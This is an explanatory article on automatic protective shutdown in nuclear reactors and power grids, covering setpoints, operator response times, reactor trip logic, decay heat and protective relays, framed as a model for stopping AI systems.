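# Automatic Protective Shutdown in Nuclear Reactors, Power Grids and Railways, and What It Implies for Stopping AI

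## What a protection system does and how fast it must act

Automatic protective shutdown means that equipment stops or disconnects a dangerous process when a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for a person. Nuclear reactors, high-voltage grids and railways all depend on it. Their hardware has little in common, but in each, harm can occur before a trained person understands what is going wrong. AI systems can also act faster than the people who supervise them, so these older industries are an obvious place to look for a model.

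### Three hazards

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium nuclei, and each split releases more neutrons that can split further nuclei. If the number of neutrons grows from one generation to the next, so does the power. Rods of neutron-absorbing material stop this chain reaction within seconds of entering the core, but the fuel still produces heat because the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and continue to decay. *Safety is the top priority*, from the German industry association KernD, explains that plants must remove this residual heat after shutdown, or the barriers that contain the radioactive material will overheat.

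On a high-voltage line, the hazard is a short circuit. Lightning or a fallen tree gives the current a path to earth or between conductors, and a current many times larger than normal flows through it. This current heats the equipment and lowers the voltage for everyone nearby. If it lasts, it can throw generators out of step with each other.

Steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, so an express train can need more than a kilometre to stop, and its driver must start braking long before a red signal. A driver who misses the advance warning and brakes only at the signal will run far past it.

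### Control and protection

A hot-water tank has both a control system and a protection system. A control system keeps a process running at its intended operating point. In the tank, this is the thermostat, which switches the heater on and off to hold the water near, say, 60 °C. A protection system acts only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. In the tank, this is the thermal cut-out, which may do nothing for years but disconnects the heater if the thermostat sticks and the water gets far too hot.

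There are two devices because the thermostat itself may be what has failed. Large installations keep the same division. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes it at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Operators there run the ATLAS detector through a control system that puts its parts into the right condition for taking data, and a separate, redundant safety system can overrule the control system and shut equipment down by itself. American regulators also check for this separation in reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes it among the points reviewers must confirm in its *Standard Review Plan* (2015), a draft guide for judging reactor trip systems.

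A trip is an automatic or manual action that stops or disconnects equipment. For example, a household circuit breaker trips when someone plugs in too many heaters. Reactor operators also call a trip a scram. The setpoint is the measured value at which a protection system acts. In a fire sprinkler, it is commonly 68 °C, the temperature at which the liquid in a small glass bulb expands enough to burst the bulb and release the water.

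Engineers have to place a setpoint above the normal fluctuations of the process and far enough below the point of harm for the equipment to finish acting in time. This requires a correct estimate of the hazard, and the estimate can be wrong. In September 2008 an electrical fault at CERN's Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. According to Sakharov, the flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis, and the laboratory had to revise its protection measures.

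A protection system drives a process into a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is contained. An escalator is safe once it stops, because people can use it as a staircase. A faulty power line is safe once breakers have cut it off, and a train is usually safe at rest. A reactor is harder to make safe because, after the control rods stop the chain reaction, coolant must keep carrying away the residual heat.

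In fail-safe equipment, loss of power, signal or pressure causes the protective action. On a heavy lorry, springs push the parking brakes on and compressed air holds them off, so a burst hose stops the lorry. American reviewers apply the same principle to a reactor's trip system, which should fail into a safe mode if it loses energy or is disconnected. This works only where the process can reach its safe state without help. Control rods can fall into a reactor core when the power fails, but an ordinary cooling pump stops, so plants also need backup power supplies.

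A protection system can make two kinds of error. A spurious trip is a protective action taken when there was no danger, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector and closes a building's fire doors. A failure on demand is a failure to act when action was needed, as when an airbag does not inflate in a crash. Moving the setpoint closer to normal operation makes failures on demand less likely but spurious trips more likely. Fail-safe design involves a similar trade-off, because a broken wire trips the plant at once when it might otherwise have gone unnoticed until an accident.

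### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time between a fault and the resulting harm if nothing intervenes. The time available to notice the fault and react is shorter, because the protective action itself takes time. For example, a train travelling at 160 km/h (about 44 metres per second) reaches a danger point 2,000 metres away in 45 seconds. If it needs 1,400 metres to stop, braking must begin within the first 600 metres, which leaves 13.5 seconds to notice and react.

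Reactor designers do the same subtraction. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, a study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, set out the version that an American standards committee was then drafting:

time for the operator = time from the event to the design limit − delay before the first alarm − time the equipment needs to take effect

The last term is easy to forget. An operator who starts a standby pump has completed the action, but the cooling water still takes time to lower the temperature. If the time left after the subtraction is too short, the designer has to automate the action or change the plant.

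### How fast trained crews respond

Whether the time is too short depends on how fast people respond. In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) put 24 crews from three American utilities through ten faults in a full-scale simulator of a boiling water reactor's control room. The sessions were part of the crews' regular refresher training, and nobody told them which fault was coming. A computer logged every switch operation. For most faults, response time was measured from the first alarm to the first significant control action, but for loss of condenser vacuum it was measured from the fault itself. The table lists six of the ten faults to show the spread in response times. Its last column gives the minimum time that the draft standard would have required designers to allow before relying on any manual action.

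| Fault | Median first action | 95th percentile | Draft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel element damage | 7 s | 22 s | 1,200 s |
| Loss of off-site power | 12 s | 55 s | 600 s |
| Turbine trip | 17 s | 54 s | 300 s |
| Condenser tube leak | 75 s | 322 s | 300 s |
| Steam relief valve failure | 89 s | 350 s | 600 s |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 185 s | 387 s | 300 s |

Fuel damage, the most severe fault in the set, got the quickest response because it comes with an unmistakable alarm and a drilled reaction, so severity does not explain these differences. The faults with slow responses were harder to diagnose. To find out which relief valve had opened, an operator had to leave the main control board and read a temperature recorder on a back panel. Loss of vacuum first appeared as a slow drop in the megawatt reading.

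Another fault shows the roles of the control system, the operators and the protection system. The control system's master controller for feedwater, the water that replaces what boils off, failed high, and the level in the vessel rose. One crew switched to manual within four seconds, before any alarm sounded, and needed to do nothing more. Eight of the 23 crews with a recorded response did not control the level in time, and the protection system tripped the reactor.

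Real crews would probably be slower than these. Beare and colleagues thought that operators in a simulator are unusually alert because they expect something to happen at any minute, and the simulator teams had four people, while two or three usually ran a unit. The simulator also could not reproduce the fear people feel in a real accident.

Even the fastest of these times looks very different when applied to power grids and railways. In the table below, the figures for reactor crews come from the simulator. The human figures for grids and railways are calculated, and show the effect of a seven-second response, the fastest median above.

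| | Time available | Automatic system | Trained person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fault | Seconds to hours, depending on the fault | Rods enter the core within seconds | Median 7 to 185 s, 95th percentile 22 to 387 s, by fault (Beare and colleagues) |
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | A fraction of a second | A few cycles of the alternating current | Far too late: 7 s is 350 cycles at 50 Hz |
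| Train at 160 km/h with 600 m to spare before it must brake | 13.5 s | Brakes go on when the margin runs out | 7 s uses up 311 m of the 600 m |

A train driver responding to a signal has a much simpler task than a crew facing many alarms at once, and will normally react in less than seven seconds. The danger on the railway is that the driver doesn't react at all. On the grid, even a highly skilled operator could not react in time.

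### Giving operators a fixed period

Reactor designers wanted a rule long before they had such data. For years they worked with an unwritten "ten-minute rule", under which a plant should need no operator action in the first ten minutes after an accident began. Bott and Haas describe how a committee of the American Nuclear Society tried to turn this into a standard in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, objected to the first draft because it wanted more automation and very long margins, such as an hour. A trial version in 1976 allowed 10 or 20 minutes depending on the class of event, but its drafters accepted that they could not justify the numbers from the evidence they had.

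The margin gave operators time to get over the initial shock, work out what had happened, plan a response and check that the automatic systems had worked.

The result was the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) sets how much time a designer must allow for an operator to act before the safety analysis can count on that action. The designer may not assume a faster response to show that the plant stays within its limits. Operators may still act sooner if they can, and a reactor has a manual trip for that purpose.

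*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee et al., 2014) gives the time allowances in the 1994 edition. For events that a reactor should expect at least once in ten years, the designer allows 5 minutes for diagnosis, then 1 minute plus 1 more for each manipulation. For events with a yearly chance between one in ten and one in a hundred, the designer allows 10 minutes for diagnosis, then 3 plus 1 per manipulation. For the rarest and worst accidents, the allowance is 20 minutes for diagnosis, then 5 plus 1 per manipulation. The designer can therefore take credit for an action that needs a single manipulation after 7, 14 or 26 minutes, respectively.

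The drafters reasoned that the worst accidents should get the longest allowance because such events are more frightening and less familiar. Beare and colleagues doubted that such accidents were less familiar, since every operator had drilled for a large pipe break, although none had seen one in a working plant. They thought clear instruments mattered at least as much. Their simulator could not show whether fear made a difference.

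There were also doubts about the numbers, which Lee and colleagues trace to simulator measurements from the mid-1980s. But in 1995 an NRC advisory committee advised the staff against using the 1994 edition to settle the question, because the committee could not review that edition's technical basis. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time limits on manual actions.

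Other countries have used a single, longer period. German practice is to plan for no manual action in the first 30 minutes, and Korean safety analyses assumed the same for every class of event. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean reactor designer, thought this excessive. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that draws coolant out of the reactor system. The analysis for the Korean plants let the leak run for 30 minutes, while the American design they derive from assumed 10. The longer assumption makes the calculated consequences worse, though it doesn't make an actual leak last longer. It also gives designers a strong reason to automate, because the plant must get through half an hour without help from operators. Lee and colleagues still wanted a check on whether the American times suited Korean plants before anyone adopted them.

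### Machines first, people later

The case for automation rests on reliability as well as speed. In the NRC's *Item B-17*, an assessment of whether to automate more operator actions, staff assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands. For trained operators, they assumed one failure in 100 during the stressful early period and one in 1,000 later on. The staff used these rough figures to set priorities and called the uncertainties very large. Beare and colleagues found that crews in simulators left out more than five per cent of required steps, which gives no reason to think the staff underestimated the operators. However, the simulator data were limited, and a skipped step is often less serious than a failed protective action.

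The early tasks also suit a machine. A protection system compares the water level with a setpoint and trips if the level is too high, whatever the cause. A crew usually wants to know the cause, and finding it took most of the time in the slow simulator runs.

NRC staff resisted when plant owners tried to shift work from automatic systems to operators. *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) repeated earlier guidance that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection". It also cited the condition in ANSI/ANS-58.8 that one wrong manipulation by one operator must not push the plant past its design requirements. One of its cases was Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, whose owner had rewritten the procedure for switching the emergency cooling pumps from their storage tank to recirculated water. The new procedure assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes after a small pipe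 break. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could manage the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically, and the plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure.

After the first minutes, operators become more useful. Stress falls, the immediate danger has usually passed, and the work becomes less predictable. Operators may have to work out which pump is still available, where to draw water from, or whether an instrument is reading correctly. Bott and Haas list qualities that make people valuable at this stage, including adaptability and the ability to notice and correct their own errors. *Item B-17* assumes the same division of labour, with operators taking 10 per cent of emergency actions in the short term and 50 per cent in the long term.

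The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without a new time rule. Its staff cited better training, plant-specific simulators, and emergency procedures that start from the symptoms on the instruments, so a crew can begin to act before identifying the accident.

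## How a reactor shuts itself down: from sensor to control rods

Most of the world's power reactors are pressurised-water reactors. Pumps push water through the core at about 155 bar, a pressure that keeps the water liquid at around 300 °C. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate supply of water, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady. The control rods hang above the core from electromagnetic drives that grip them only while current flows, so cutting the current drops the rods into the core.

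The American manufacturer Westinghouse built many of these plants. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, an NRC training text, describes the path from sensor to control rods in enough detail to follow a single trip.

### One trip, step by step

If the electrical load on the plant suddenly drops, the turbine takes less steam, the steam generators remove less heat, and the coolant warms and expands. Pressure in the pressurizer then climbs from its normal 2,235 psi (154 bar) towards the high-pressure setpoint of 2,385 psi (164 bar).

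Four sensors measure that pressure, each with its own cable route and power supply. Each sensor and its electronics form a channel. The channel ends in a bistable, an electronic switch that compares the reading with the setpoint. The bistable puts out a steady voltage until the reading reaches the setpoint, when the voltage falls to zero.

Every bistable feeds relays in two independent sets of logic circuits, called train A and train B. A relay holds a contact closed as long as it receives voltage, so the first bistable to trip opens one contact in each train. The reactor keeps running, because a shutdown requires two of the four channels to trip.

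When a second channel reaches the setpoint, the open contacts cut the current to a small coil in each train's trip breaker. The coil has been holding back a spring, which now throws the breaker open. The two breakers are in series on the line that feeds the rod drives, so opening either one cuts power to every drive. Between 40 and 60 clusters of rods then fall into the core.

Each of these steps happens through a loss of voltage, so a cut wire or a dead power supply pushes the system towards a trip. This is the fail-safe principle. The breaker is harder to protect in this way because it is a mechanical device and can stick. *Westinghouse RPS System Description* shows a second coil in each breaker, the shunt trip coil, which works the opposite way. It carries no current in normal operation, and a trip signal energises it to open the breaker. American regulators required automatic use of this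 coil after breakers at the Salem plant failed to open in 1983. Using two different principles for the same protective job is an example of diversity.

Operators have two manual trip switches in the control room. Either one signals both trains, and the switches do not depend on the automatic trip circuits.

Technicians can test most of this equipment while the reactor runs. In the newer solid-state version, a tester sends pulses too short for the breaker coil to respond to through the logic. To test a breaker, technicians close a bypass breaker alongside it so that the rods keep their power. If anyone tries to close both bypass breakers at once, both open, which prevents a test from disabling the two trains together.

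### How long a trip takes

*Reactor Protective Instrumentation Response Times*, a table for a pressurised-water reactor of another American make, lists limits of 1.15 seconds for pressure and steam-generator-level signals and 0.58 seconds for low coolant flow. These limits cover the path from the sensor to the loss of power at the rod drives. The rods then take roughly two seconds to fall through a core almost four metres tall, because the water slows them down.

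A pressure trip therefore takes a little over three seconds from the moment the reading crosses the setpoint, less than half the fastest median time the simulator crews needed for their first action.

Plants can measure these response times only while shut down. The safety analysis uses longer times than engineers expect, and start-up tests at several Westinghouse plants gave shorter times than those in the analysis, according to the NRC.

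### What the plant measures

The table gives the main trip variables and setpoints for a Westinghouse plant with four coolant loops, from the NRC's *Reactor Protection System*, an earlier version of the same training material. Neutron flux, a measure of how many neutrons are passing through the core, is used as a proxy for power.

| Measured quantity | Trip setpoint | Channels that must agree | Purpose |
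|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron flux | Above 109% of full power | 2 of 4 | Keeps the fuel from overheating |
| Neutron flux during start-up | Above 25% of full power | 2 of 4 | Stops an unintended rise in power |
| High coolant pressure | Above 2,385 psi (164 bar) | 2 of 4 | Protects the vessel and pipes |
| Low coolant pressure | Below 1,865 psi (129 bar) | 2 of 4 | Keeps steam from blanketing the fuel |
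| Coolant flow | Below 90% in a loop | 2 of 3 in that loop | Keeps heat moving out of the core |
| Steam-generator water level | Below 11.5% of the instrument's range | 2 of 3 in any one generator | Preserves the route by which heat leaves the coolant |

Several signals can reveal the same fault. If the coolant pumps lose power, the flow meters will register the drop in flow, but the plant also measures the voltage and frequency of the pumps' power supply and whether their breakers have opened. The voltage signal can trip the reactor before the flow has fallen far. For each accident in the safety analysis, NRC reviewers look for at least two means of responding that rely on different measurements, in case one measurement is wrong.

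Some trips must be disabled at certain times. The 25 per cent flux trip would prevent a plant from ever reaching full power, so operators may block it once two of the four channels read above 10 per cent. The trip returns automatically when three channels fall below 10 per cent again. Nobody can block the 109 per cent flux trip or the high-pressure trip.

One important setpoint moves with conditions in the plant. The danger it addresses is a film of steam on the surface of a fuel rod, which insulates the rod and lets its metal cladding overheat. No sensor measures how close the hottest rod is to this point. The protection system instead measures ΔT, the rise in coolant temperature across the core, and compares it with a limit that it recalculates continuously. Without the terms that correct for slow sensors and rapid changes, the limit is:

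ΔT setpoint = ΔT₀ × [K₁ − K₂(T − T′) + K₃(P − P′) − f(ΔI)]

Here ΔT₀ is the temperature rise at full power, T is the average coolant temperature and P is the pressure. T′ and P′ are their normal full-power values, and the K terms are constants that engineers set. The term f(ΔI) lowers the setpoint when too much of the power comes from the top or bottom half of the core. Hotter coolant and lower pressure both reduce the margin before the steam film forms, so both lower the setpoint. The trip is meant to happen while the heat flow needed to form the film is still at least 1.30 times the actual heat flow.

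### Choosing a setpoint

Engineers choose a fixed setpoint by working back from the safety limit, the value that the plant must not exceed because a barrier such as the fuel cladding could fail beyond it. The analytical limit, the value at which the accident analysis assumes that the trip begins, is below the safety limit because the measured value keeps rising while the signal travels and the rods fall.

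The setpoint has to be more cautious than the analytical limit because a flux channel that reads low would trip late, and a channel that was accurate at its last calibration may have drifted since. The NRC's 1975 review plan required designers to allow for normal drift and to place the setpoint in a part of the instrument's range where it is as accurate as the accident analysis assumed.

The 109 per cent flux setpoint could be calculated as follows, using assumed values for the other numbers. Suppose the accident analysis relies on a trip by 118 per cent of full power, the instruments could read 6 points low, and engineers keep 3 points in reserve. The highest acceptable setpoint is then 118 − 6 − 3 = 109 per cent.

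The remaining gap, from 109 per cent down to normal full power, is the operating margin. It absorbs ordinary fluctuations and leaves room for milder responses before a trip. If any of the four flux channels exceeds 103 per cent, an interlock stops operators and the control system from withdrawing rods. The ΔT trip has a similar buffer. When two channels come within 3 per cent of its setpoint, the plant blocks rod withdrawal and starts to reduce the turbine's load.

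A larger operating margin would reduce spurious trips, but it requires better instruments, a less cautious analysis or lower power. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for two reactors proposed in Texas, describes a trip triggered by radiation near the steam pipes. Its setpoint had to be above the background level but low enough to detect a large release from damaged fuel promptly. The Texas design eventually left out this trip.

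### Boiling-water reactors

In a boiling-water reactor, such as the two proposed in Texas, the water boils in the core itself. Equipment that separates and dries the steam fills the space above the core, so high-pressure water pushes the rods in from below, against gravity. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that the rods are fully in "within a handful of seconds", so insertion takes about as long as in a pressurised-water reactor.

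This method needs stored pressure and, in many plants, a tank to receive the displaced water. If the tank is already full, the rods cannot move properly, so the protection system measures the water in it and trips the reactor while there is still enough room for the rods to go in. The Texas design also uses the pressure in the line that charges the rod drives as a trip signal. A pressurised-water plant has less need of such trips because its rods drop in under their own weight.

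The Texas reactors would also have had a backup scram system. Compressed air holds shut the valves that start rod insertion, and the backup system releases that air by energising other valves. It needs power to act, like the shunt coil in a Westinghouse breaker, so it complements equipment that acts when power is lost.

### Heat after the trip

The residual heat that the fuel gives off after a trip is also called decay heat. In the 1940s the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out a simple approximation for it:

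P(t) = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P₀ is the reactor's thermal power before the trip, t is the time since the trip, and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The first term in the brackets falls as time passes. The second corrects for radioactive fragments that had not yet built up, and it matters most for a reactor that ran only briefly.

For a core that has produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year, or about 31.6 million seconds, the second term is about 0.032 throughout the first day after shutdown.

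| Time since trip | Value in brackets | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.000 − 0.032 = 0.968 | 6.0% | 181 MW |
| 1 hour | 0.194 − 0.032 ≈ 0.163 | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.103 − 0.032 = 0.071 | 0.44% | 13 MW |

The one-second figure is the roughest because the formula is less accurate in the first seconds. The core's total heat is also much higher at that point, because the rods are still falling and some fission continues.

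Decay heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly. It drops by only a little more than half between one hour and one day after the trip. Removing the heat by boiling water at atmospheric pressure would take almost 50 tonnes of water an hour at the one-hour mark and about 21 tonnes an hour after one day. If nothing replaces that water, it eventually boils away and the core melts, even if the trip worked perfectly.

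### Starting emergency cooling

After an ordinary trip, the steam generators remove the decay heat. If a pipe breaks and the coolant escapes, the plant needs replacement water, and the protection system starts emergency cooling through a separate set of outputs. Another chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes this process.

The usual sign of a leak is low pressure. Emergency cooling starts at 1,807 psi (125 bar), a little below the low-pressure trip at 1,865 psi, so in a slow leak the rods normally fall before the pumps start. A pressure rise of 3.5 psi (0.24 bar) in the containment, the strong building around the reactor, is a backup signal for leaks that the others miss. Two more signals detect broken steam pipes, and operators can start emergency cooling by hand.

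Any of these signals trips the reactor if it is still running. The signal also starts pumps that inject water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, and sends backup water to the steam generators. Valves close on most of the pipes that pass through the containment wall. The emergency diesel generators start even if the outside grid is working, and run without load until they are needed.

This part of the system cannot work by losing voltage, because pumps need electricity. The logic energises master relays, each of which can energise up to four more relays that start pumps and move valves. A broken wire here could stop a pump from starting. The plant therefore has two complete sets of equipment, called trains, each with its own pumps and diesel generator, and one train is enough to handle an accident.

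The start signal latches, meaning it stays on after its cause has gone. A timer also prevents operators from resetting it for the first 45 to 60 seconds, so that nobody can interrupt the sequence while valves are still moving. A reset after that removes only the start signal, and the pumps continue to run until an operator stops them.

The reset also blocks any further automatic start of emergency cooling until operators start the system manually or close the reactor's trip breakers again. If the leak worsens in the meantime, a person has to notice it and act. After the reset, the crew decides how much cooling the core gets and can misjudge this, as operators did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

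Operators can also block some signals in advance. Pressure falls during a planned cooldown just as it does in a leak, so below 1,915 psi (132 bar) they may block the low-pressure signal. The signal returns automatically when the pressure rises again. They cannot block the containment signal.

### How often reactors trip, and how often a trip would fail

The nuclear industry counts unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year of running. American reactors averaged several in the early 1980s, but in recent years the average has been below one. The NRC increases its oversight of a plant that has more than three. Most protective trips come from ordinary disturbances, such as a turbine fault.

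A trip system that fails only once in tens of thousands of demands leaves almost no failures to count, so analysts have to estimate its failure probability from the failure rates of sensors, relays and breakers. The NRC's training material reports results from risk studies of two Westinghouse plants, Surry in Virginia and Sequoyah in Tennessee. These results are enough to calculate roughly what failure probability the studies used.

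At Surry, accidents in which the trip system fails make up 6.3 per cent of the estimated risk of core damage. If the trip system always failed, the total risk would be 1,300 times greater. This part of the risk is proportional to the probability that the system fails, so that probability must be about 0.063 ÷ 1,300, or 5 in 100,000 demands. The same calculation for Sequoyah, with 1.3 per cent and a factor of 450, gives 3 in 100,000. Both are lower than the 1 in 10,000 that NRC staff assumed in *Item B-17* for automatic safety controls generally.

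The largest uncertainty in such estimates is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several redundant parts at once. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) looked for such failures in the records of Westinghouse trip systems from 1984 to 1995. They found few significant ones, and falling failure counts for several components (*Reliability Study*; executive summary published as Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System*).

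Most earlier estimates had identified trip breakers as the main weakness. In the 1998 study, common-cause breaker failures contributed less than 10 per cent of the chance that the system would fail, or about 30 per cent when the analysts assumed that operators would press the manual trip switch if the automatic trip failed. The manual switch can make up for a failed sensor or logic circuit, but it works through the same two breakers. If the breakers add the same probability of failure either way, their larger share implies that the manual switch reduces the total chance of failure by a factor of at least three.

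## How relays detect a fault and disconnect part of a power grid

A reactor trip ends when either of two breakers opens and the rods fall. A power grid has thousands of breakers, and for each fault its protection system must open only the few needed to disconnect the faulty part. It also has much less time to act than a reactor's protection system does.

### What a short circuit does

A 400 kV line might carry 1,000 amperes on an ordinary day. In a short circuit, the current can reach 10,000 amperes within about a hundredth of a second. Heating rises with the square of the current, so ten times the current heats the conductors a hundred times as fast. The short circuit also lowers the voltage, which endangers nearby power stations.

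All the generators on a grid turn in step. The turbine pushes the generator's rotor forward, and the electrical load holds it back equally. During a nearby fault, the voltage is too low for the generator to send out much power, but the turbine keeps pushing, so the rotor speeds up and runs ahead of the rest of the grid. If breakers remove the fault early enough, the grid pulls the rotor back into step. If they open too late, the rotor swings past the angle at which the grid can still hold it, and the generator has to disconnect.

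The critical clearing time is the longest a fault can last without this happening. For a fault close to a large power station, it is typically about 0.2 seconds. Suppose a fully loaded generator is running 30 degrees ahead of the grid when a fault stops it from delivering any power. With typical inertia, the rotor gains about 11 degrees in 0.1 seconds and 45 degrees in 0.2 seconds. If the fault lasts 0.21 seconds, the gain reaches about 50 degrees and the generator cannot recover. The critical clearing time is longer if the fault is further away or the generator is lightly loaded.

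### From the line to the breaker

A direct connection to a 400 kV line would destroy a relay, so relays measure scaled-down copies of the line's current and voltage. A current transformer, an iron ring around the conductor with a coil wound on it, produces the smaller current, for example 1 ampere for every 2,000 in the line. A voltage transformer reduces the voltage to roughly 100 volts.

These copies go to a protective relay, which does much more than the relays in a reactor's trip logic. Older designs used a spinning metal disc that closed a contact after turning far enough. Modern ones are small computers that sample the current and voltage many times each cycle and compare the results with their settings.

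When the relay finds a fault, it connects the substation's battery to a trip coil in the circuit breaker. The coil releases a catch, and a spring or compressed gas drives the breaker's contacts apart. The alternating current continues as an arc across the gap until it next passes through zero, when the breaker can put the arc out. The relay takes one or two cycles and the breaker two or three, so the fault is disconnected after 60 to 100 milliseconds on a 50 Hz grid.

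A grid breaker's trip coil needs current to work, like the shunt coil in a Westinghouse reactor breaker, and there is usually no second coil that opens the breaker on loss of voltage. Engineers deliberately made grid breakers this way, although it means they are not fail-safe. If loss of battery power opened the breakers, one flat battery would disconnect every line at a substation even if none had a fault. Utilities instead accept the risk that a breaker will not open during a fault, and reduce it with duplicate trip coils, often duplicate batteries, and an alarm that sounds if the trip circuit breaks.

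A breaker can still stick, so the trip signal also starts a timer. If current is still flowing after about 0.15 seconds, a breaker-failure relay trips all the neighbouring breakers that could feed the fault. Tripping them all disconnects more of the grid than the fault required. Clearing the fault this way takes roughly a quarter of a second, which can exceed the critical clearing time, so planners have to check this slower case separately. If a whole substation loses its protection, relays at neighbouring substations have to clear the fault.

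### Overcurrent relays

A short circuit raises the current on many lines, and the relays on all of them measure the increase. If every relay tripped, a fallen branch could black out a region. Disconnecting only the faulted part is called selectivity, and the main types of relay differ mostly in how they achieve it.

An overcurrent relay uses time. It trips when the current exceeds a setting, and the larger the current, the sooner it trips. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes electrical standards, defines several curves for this. The most common is the standard inverse curve:

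t = TMS × 0.14 / [(I/Is)^0.02 − 1]

Here t is the time to trip in seconds, I is the measured current and Is is the setting. TMS, the time multiplier setting, is a number the engineer chooses to make the relay slower or faster. For a current ten times the setting and a TMS of 0.1, 10^0.02 is 1.047, so t = 0.1 × 0.14 / 0.047, or about 0.3 seconds.

Schneider Electric's *Appendix D IEC255 Inverse Time Tables* also gives formulas for two steeper curves. With a TMS of 0.1, the three curves give these times:

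| Current as a multiple of the setting | Standard inverse | Very inverse | Extremely inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 s | 1.35 s | 2.67 s |
| 5 | 0.43 s | 0.34 s | 0.33 s |
| 10 | 0.30 s | 0.15 s | 0.08 s |

The long delay at low multiples lets harmless surges pass, such as the current a large motor draws when it starts.

Engineers achieve selectivity by giving relays different time multiplier settings (TMS). For example, a line from a substation might supply several villages in a row, with a relay at the start of each stretch. The relay on the last stretch has a TMS of 0.1 and the one before it 0.2. If a fault on the last stretch draws ten times the relays' pickup current, the last relay trips in 0.3 seconds. The earlier relay would take 0.6 seconds, so the fault is normally cleared before that relay trips. If the last breaker sticks, the earlier relay trips its own breaker as backup.

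Each additional relay adds 0.3 seconds. With four in a row, the relay closest to the substation takes 1.2 seconds to act, even though faults there draw the most current. That delay is tolerable on a village supply but far too slow near a large power station. In high-voltage grids, current also reaches a fault from both ends of a line, so no single order of delays suits every fault. The relay manufacturer Protecta therefore offers its overcurrent function as main protection at medium voltage, and as backup or overload protection at high voltage.

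### Distance relays

A distance relay estimates how far away a fault is by dividing the voltage at its end of the line by the current flowing into the line. The result is an impedance in ohms, which indicates distance because a line has a nearly constant impedance per kilometre, commonly around 0.3 ohms.

A 100 km line has an impedance of about 30 ohms. In normal operation, a distance relay might measure 231 kV from one conductor to earth and 1,000 amperes, which gives 231 ohms. If a fault 40 km away pulls the voltage down to 120 kV and drives the current up to 10,000 amperes, the result is 12 ohms, the impedance of 40 km of line. With fewer power stations running, both the voltage and the current would be lower, but their ratio would still be 12 ohms. The speed of an overcurrent relay, however, depends on how much current the grid can supply at the time.

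The relay compares the impedance with three overlapping zones. The table assumes that the next line also has an impedance of 30 ohms.

| Zone | What it covers | Setting | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 80% of the relay's own line | 24 ohms | None |
| 2 | The whole line and a little beyond | 36 ohms | 0.3 to 0.5 s |
| 3 | The whole of the next line as well | 66 ohms | About 1 s |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end because the measurements can be off by several per cent. If it covered the full 30 ohms, a fault just beyond the far substation could read as 29 ohms and trip a healthy line. Zone 2 covers the remaining fifth of the line, with a delay so that the next line's relay can trip first. Zone 3 is backup for a failure at the next substation.

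The zone 2 delay is longer than a typical critical clearing time, which is a problem for faults near the far end of the line. But those faults fall within zone 1 of the relay at that end. That relay trips at once and sends a signal over a communication link, which allows the first relay to trip without its delay.

Heavy loading can make a distance relay trip a healthy line. If the voltage falls by 15 per cent while the current rises to 3,000 amperes, the ratio of voltage to current is about 65 ohms, which is within the reach of zone 3. Relays also measure the timing between the voltage and current waves, which normally distinguishes a load from a fault but may not in extreme conditions, as happened on an overloaded line in Ohio during the 2003 blackout.

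A power swing can also make a relay trip when there is no fault on the line. After a large disturbance, generators speed up and slow down relative to each other, and the impedance measured at a relay can drift into a tripping zone. A fault changes the impedance almost instantly and a swing changes it gradually, so relays often have a function that blocks the trip if the impedance takes long enough to cross a set band.

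In ReliabilityFirst's *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026), engineers at the relay manufacturer SEL described how this failed in Brazil in August 2023. The impedance crossed the band in less than half a cycle, and several schemes for blocking trips during power swings did not work as intended. SEL explained that swings are faster than they used to be because wind and solar plants connect through electronics and add little rotating mass. SEL was also presenting its own relay as a remedy, but the weakness it described applies to any scheme that assumes swings are slow.

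### Differential relays

A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. If 1,000 amperes flow into a line at one end and 1,000 flow out at the other, the difference is zero. During a fault on some other line, 9,000 amperes might flow through this one, but the difference is still zero. If the fault is on the line itself, current flows in from both ends, perhaps 8,000 amperes from one and 5,000 from the other. None flows out at either end, so the difference is 13,000 amperes.

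A differential relay needs no delay to be selective, because only a fault between its two measuring points produces a large difference between the currents measured there. However, it provides no backup for neighbouring equipment, and on a long line it needs a reliable link to carry measurements from one end to the other.

In practice the difference is never exactly zero, because current transformers have errors that grow when the current is very large. The relay therefore adds up the sizes of the currents and trips only if the difference is a large enough share of that sum. If the 9,000 amperes pass through the line and one current transformer reads 5 per cent low, the false difference is 450 amperes, under 3 per cent of the sum, so the relay does not trip. For the fault on the line itself, the difference is 100 per cent of the sum.

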